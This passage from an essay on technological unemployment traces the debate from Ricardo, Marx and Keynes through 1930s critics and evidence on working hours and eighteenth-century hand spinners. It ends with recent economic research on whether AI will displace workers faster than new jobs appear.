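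To keep all 130 workers on the remaining £5,500, the owner would have to pay them about £42 each instead of the invented wage of £100. They could not survive on that if £100 was barely enough to live on and goods had not become much cheaper. In the first year, lower wages would only divide the same small stock of necessities among more people. Wicksell's argument is better over a longer period, because the rehired workers add to output and so to the stock that supports labour in later years.

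*Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (Samuelson, 1988) defended Ricardo's claim that machinery can reduce total output. Ricardo assumed that the number of workers adjusts until wages are just enough to live on. If a machine lowers the demand for labour, the population therefore shrinks and produces less in total, while landlords and capitalists receive more. Wicksell thought output could not fall this way in an efficient economy, where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Samuelson answered that an economy can remain efficient even when a profitable invention reduces its total output.

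This defence supports Ricardo on output but gives him less support on unemployment. In Samuelson's version the labour market clears, so everyone who remains has work, and output falls because the population has shrunk. Few economists would now assume that changes in population keep wages at subsistence. Without that assumption, Wicksell's argument about the long run is stronger, and machinery harms workers by lowering their pay. The hand-loom weavers' experience was closer to this than to Ricardo's example, since their number rose between 1806 and 1820 while their earnings more than halved.

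Another of Ricardo's cases avoids the dispute about output. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that he would get a better return by feeding horses the food that supports fifty of them. The farm may then produce more and still support fewer people, because the horses eat what the men used to eat.

### Marx's reserve army

Ricardo expected machinery to take a rising share of capital, but he thought that saving would increase total capital fast enough for the demand for labour to keep rising. Karl Marx accepted much of Ricardo's argument but not this expectation. In *Capital* (1867), as Küsters and Schneider explain, he argued that under capitalism a growing share of capital goes into machinery compared with labour, and that this keeps creating what he called a reserve army of unemployed workers, on which the system depends. In his account, displaced workers have skills that nobody wants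 any longer and must look for jobs in an overcrowded market. Marx blamed the way capitalists used machines, not the machines themselves, and believed that in a communist society the same machines could shorten everyone's working day.

### A shortage of funds or a shortage of uses

In Ricardo's main example there is plenty of useful work to do. He agreed with Adam Smith that people's desire for comforts and ornaments has no limit. The 75 workers are idle because the capital that used to support them is now in a machine. Keynes's definition compares how fast we find ways to save labour with how fast we find new uses for it, and does not mention capital.

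Keynes's and Ricardo's explanations differ when an employer finds a better way of organising a shift. The change can cause technological unemployment in Keynes's sense, but it ties up hardly any capital. On Ricardo's reasoning, the employer would still have the money that used to pay the discharged workers and could hire them for something else, as in his earlier example of the stocking trade.

Ricardo and Keynes also differed over saving. Ricardo wanted owners to save more, because their savings would become wages. On Keynes's account of the slump, more saving without more investment would have put still more people out of work.

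## Why Keynes called it temporary, and what has happened since

Keynes expected technological unemployment to pass because he thought it came from changes happening at different speeds, not from a shortage of useful work. In the text that the Economics Network reprints, he blamed the troubles of 1930 on technical efficiency growing faster than the economy could absorb labour, a standard of life that had improved a little too quickly, and a world banking system that was keeping interest rates from falling far enough. He did not explain how a rising standard of life could do harm, though he may have meant that wages had risen faster than industry could afford. His point about interest rates is clearer, since firms build and hire more when loans are cheap.

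Past growth supported Keynes's case that the problem was temporary. He estimated that living standards in Europe and the United States had risen about fourfold in the age of machines, even though the population had grown enormously. Many old jobs had disappeared, yet far more people were employed than before, so employers had evidently found new uses for labour. Keynes saw no sign that people had run out of things to want, and called unemployment an anomaly "in a world full of wants".

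Keynes expected the inventions that were putting people out of work in 1930 to make their grandchildren richer. He predicted that a century later the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high, which requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year.

### New work or less work

Keynes divided human needs into two classes. We feel absolute needs whatever other people have, but relative needs only because satisfying them makes us feel superior to others. He accepted that relative needs might have no limit, but thought that absolute needs could be met fairly soon and that people would then prefer to put their energy into something other than getting richer. He called the struggle for subsistence the economic problem, and thought it might be solved or nearly solved within a hundred years, assuming no important wars and no important increase in population.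 People would share the remaining work as widely as possible, in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week", because most of them would still need some work to be content.

Technological unemployment can end through new uses for labour or through shorter hours. New jobs appear if people go on wanting more goods and services, while a shorter week becomes attractive once they feel they have enough.

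Keynes did not say how long the "temporary phase of maladjustment" would last. His hundred-year forecast was about the economic problem. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren—90 Years Later*, points out that the essay does not examine how people find new uses for labour. It also does not consider that people might spend too little to keep everyone employed, a central subject of Keynes's *General Theory* in 1936.

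The fifteen-hour week would also require large gains in productivity. To become eight times richer while cutting their week from 48 hours to 15, people would have to produce about 26 times as much per hour, which takes growth of 3.3 per cent a year for a century. Even a fourfold rise in living standards, with the same cut in hours, would take 2.6 per cent a year. Keynes did not make this calculation, and his readers could easily assume that the same progress would fully provide both the goods and the leisure.

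### Doubts in the 1930s

Many economists thought Keynes was wrong to expect that people would one day have enough. In 1933 the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Economic Aspects of Mechanical Progress* quoted the British official Arthur Salter's remark that "human demand is illimitable", and concluded that a permanent shortage of jobs was impossible. On this view, displaced workers make new things for each other, and people consume more instead of working less.

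Unlimited wants create jobs only if people spend. In *Is Mechanization a Danger?* (1933), the Cambridge economist Dennis Robertson quotes T. E. Gregory, who had written on technological unemployment in 1930, as saying that people want the security of holding money as well as more goods, and do not always choose the goods. Robertson granted that everything might come right in the end, but he noticed that machines were now entering music, street-cleaning and housework, the kinds of service that economists expected to take in former factory workers. He thought it likely that for the next half-century progress would keep reducing large groups of workers to near "economic worthlessness for long periods of time".

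Optimists still usually relied on McCulloch's argument that labour-saving methods release purchasing power. Hansen (1931), in *Institutional Frictions and Technological Unemployment*, called this argument a fallacy. One weakness is that if a factory saves £100 in wages and cuts its prices by the same amount, its customers have £100 more to spend but the displaced workers have £100 less. Total spending has not risen, so there is no extra money yet to pay for re-employing them. Hansen then asked when employers would take such workers back, and how rigid wages, fixed prices, tight credit and monopoly affected their chances. If he was right that these conditions mattered, the length of the unemployment depends on how freely wages and prices can move, and Keynes could not assume that it would be short.

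Slichter, who had first used the term in print, gave a fuller account of the delay in 1932, which Katselidis and colleagues summarise. New methods change the kind of worker employers need, so even an equal number of new jobs may not suit the people who lost the old ones. Wages also adjust slowly. When better machines make capital goods cheaper and bring prices down, money wages stay about the same, so labour becomes relatively expensive and managers look for more ways to do without it.

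Slichter added that firms introduce labour-saving devices too quickly because the rest of the community bears most of the cost. He wanted employers to pay a "dismissal wage" to everyone they laid off permanently. If letting a worker go cost $200 or $300, a firm might find it cheaper to retrain that worker for another department. He had less faith in shorter hours. Workers would want higher hourly pay to make up for the lost time, and he thought firms could afford this only if the change also brought large savings in overheads. This is a serious objection to Keynes's fifteen-hour week as a near-term cure for unemployment, but a weaker objection to it as a picture of life in 2030.

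Emil Lederer, a German-speaking economist whom the Nazis had driven to New York, attacked the word "temporary". "Human life itself is also temporary," he wrote in 1938, and economics should care about changes that matter to one generation even if later ones absorb them. He also separated inventions that create new products, which expand production and employment, from rationalisation, which he blamed for technological unemployment. He believed that the nineteenth century had brought many new products, while most technical progress in his own day was about cutting costs. His distinction helps explain when new uses for labour might fail to keep up, which Keynes had not tried to explain. His view did badly as a forecast, since the decades after the war brought plenty of new products.

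According to a history of the debate that EconoSpeak quotes, by the 1940s theorists broadly accepted that no mechanism guaranteed new jobs for workers displaced by technology. Full employment during the Second World War, and the spread of Keynesian policies for maintaining it, then ended the worry and the argument. Displaced workers did find jobs, but governments had created much of the demand for their labour, so this is only weak evidence that markets would have reemployed them unaided.

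### Working hours since 1930

Crafts (2022), in *The 15-Hour Week*, tested Keynes's forecasts on Britain. Income per head in 2011 was just over five times its 1931 level, already within the range Keynes forecast with two decades to go. Hours fell much less than he forecast. Men in work averaged 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, a drop of about a quarter, while a fifteen-hour week would be 780 hours a year.

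If everyone in Britain had cut their hours in the same proportion, from 1,840 a year to 780, they would have worked close to Keynes's fifteen-hour week. With output per hour unchanged, income per head in 2011 would have been lower than it was, but still about twice the 1931 level. Instead, people took most of the productivity gain as higher consumption. This counts against Keynes's view that they would soon have enough, although individual workers can rarely choose a fifteen-hour job even if they want one.

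Crafts gets a different result when he counts hours over a lifetime. He combined working hours with life tables and the share of men in work at each age to estimate what a man of 20 could expect. In 1931 such a man could expect fewer than five years of retirement, and in 2011 more than sixteen. His expected lifetime hours outside paid work, excluding sleep, rose by 58 per cent over that period. Crafts estimates that they would have risen by only 53 per cent with a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that experts of the 1930s foresaw.

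More than two-thirds of the extra time came in retirement, and some of it went on housework. Leisure alone rose by about 42 per cent, while Crafts thinks Keynes would have expected about 56 per cent. People also work long weeks partly because they have to save for a longer retirement. Avenir Suisse, a Swiss think tank, estimates that a university student aged 20 today will average about 20 hours of work a week over a lifetime, compared with more than 40 for someone born in 1930.

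Crafts's figures cover only men. The share of married women with jobs rose from about 10 per cent in 1931 to 49 per cent in 1971, though many worked part-time. An economy running out of uses for labour would be unlikely to have taken in so many new workers. For those forty years, at least, the evidence favours Keynes's expectation of new work over his expectation of less work.

But average hours don't show whether people wanted the free time. In 2012, when rich countries were still recovering from a financial crisis, Skidelsky argued that automation had given a growing minority "unwanted leisure" through unemployment, too few hours or forced withdrawal from work, while most people still worked about 40 hours a week. He blamed this mainly on the well-off, who had taken most of the gains from higher productivity. Some of the unemployment he saw came from the slump, so it is hard to say how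 much was technological. His point about distribution still holds, because a society can be rich enough for a short working week even if many of its members can't afford one.

### The hand spinners

The best evidence that technological unemployment can last for decades comes from eighteenth-century Britain. Before the factories, women spun wool, cotton and flax at home, often fitting the work around the farming seasons. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article, the economic historian Ben Schneider estimates that spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 per cent of the British population. Machines took over nearly all the spinning in the next few decades, and by 1830 a spinner's productivity had risen more than a hundredfold.

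Nobody kept national unemployment figures, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources that mention the work available to women. The most important are the agricultural writer Arthur Young's reports from around 1770, Frederick Eden's survey of the poor in 1797, and the replies of 1,563 parishes to the Poor Law Commission of 1834. Young found work for women almost everywhere, and Eden found it scarce or seasonal in only a few places. In 1834, 34 per cent of the parishes reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 per cent reported none.

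Comparing different places at different dates could mislead, so Schneider also tracked the places that appear in both Young's reports and the 1834 replies. Spinning had gone on in more than 40 per cent of them. By 1834 none of them mentioned it, and half reported little or irregular work for women. The new textile factories could not have made up the loss, because in 1851 they employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

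Schneider concludes that unemployment and underemployment lasted into at least the 1830s, about sixty years after the first machines. The sources do not show how many women were out of work, or for how long. Other changes, such as a fall in demand for women's labour on farms, may also have contributed to what the parishes reported. Many of the women without work in 1834 were too young to have lost a spinning job themselves, but they lived in places where little had replaced the work their mothers or grandmothers had done.

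Schneider calls the case atypical because few technologies have hit so large an occupation so hard. It is a clear counterexample to the belief that displaced workers never wait decades for new jobs, though it does not show that most do. If Keynes's "temporary" can mean sixty years, the people affected can take little comfort from it.

### Artificial intelligence and the same question of speed

Economists now argue about artificial intelligence in much the same terms. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) conclude that if AI displaces workers faster than the economy reabsorbs them, competing firms will automate more than is good even for the firms themselves, because displaced workers are also customers.

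An example with their proportions but invented dollar amounts shows how. A worker costs $100 and AI can do the job for $30, so the firm saves $70. The worker recovers $30 of the lost pay through a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the missing $70 on this industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If seven identical firms share the market equally, the firm that laid off the worker bears only $5 of this loss and its rivals bear the other $30.

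Each further job is harder to automate, so firms stop at some point. With these proportions, each of the seven firms automates 65 per cent of its jobs, although each would earn more if all seven stopped at 35 per cent. In general, the gap between these two shares is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, where ℓ is the lost sales per automated job, N is the number of firms and k measures how quickly the cost of bringing in AI rises. The gap is zero for a monopolist, who bears the whole loss, and it grows with the number of competitors. Foreseeing the problem does not help firms avoid it, because each one gains by automating regardless of what the others do.

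Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated job equal to the loss that falls on rivals, $30 in the example. A basic income would support workers but not change a firm's decision, because it adds the same amount to spending however many jobs the firm automates. Slichter similarly complained in 1932 that firms did not bear the costs of displacement. Severance pay, which is close to his dismissal wage, narrows the gap in the model but closes it only if the pay replaces all the lost income.

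The model can't be used to predict whether unemployment will last. It covers only one period, so it leaves out how workers find new jobs over time, and it assumes that they recover only part of their income. If they recovered all of it, the gap would disappear, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spent half, firms in the example would automate about 61 per cent of jobs instead of 65. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a "structural vulnerability", not a crisis already under way.

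How much income workers recover depends on whether new work appears for them. The economist Anton Korinek expects machine labour to become abundant, in which case new jobs need not help human workers, because machines could do those jobs too. Robertson's 1933 article already contained an extreme version of this idea, borrowed from the economist A. C. Pigou: a machine that exactly duplicates a manual worker and can do nothing else. David Autor, who studies how occupations change, puts more weight on new kinds of work, but his research only partly supports optimism. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, he and his colleagues found in 2024 that displacement had intensified over four decades and that new work had not always kept pace. The history of new occupations is good evidence about machines that could do only some tasks, but much weaker evidence about machines that could learn a new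 occupation as quickly as people do.

So far AI has mostly taken over parts of jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026). American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet there is a shortage of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists check patients' histories, judge urgency and take responsibility for reports, and an ageing population needs more scans. Forecasters can correctly predict that AI will do a task but wrongly conclude that the job will disappear, though this example does not show that people will keep the remaining tasks.

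The American unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America (December 2026), while the number of jobs fell by 6,000. AI had therefore not caused mass unemployment by then. But the rate was about as low in 1927, shortly before the Depression, so a low rate does not rule out mass unemployment later. The rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and counts graduates who have settled for worse jobs as employed.

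Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (August 2026), in a paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. A national average can hide this kind of damage. The gap alone does not show whether the missing workers are unemployed, studying or working in other occupations, and only the first group would be technologically unemployed. To learn how long any unemployment lasts, researchers would have to follow the same young people for several years and see what work they find.
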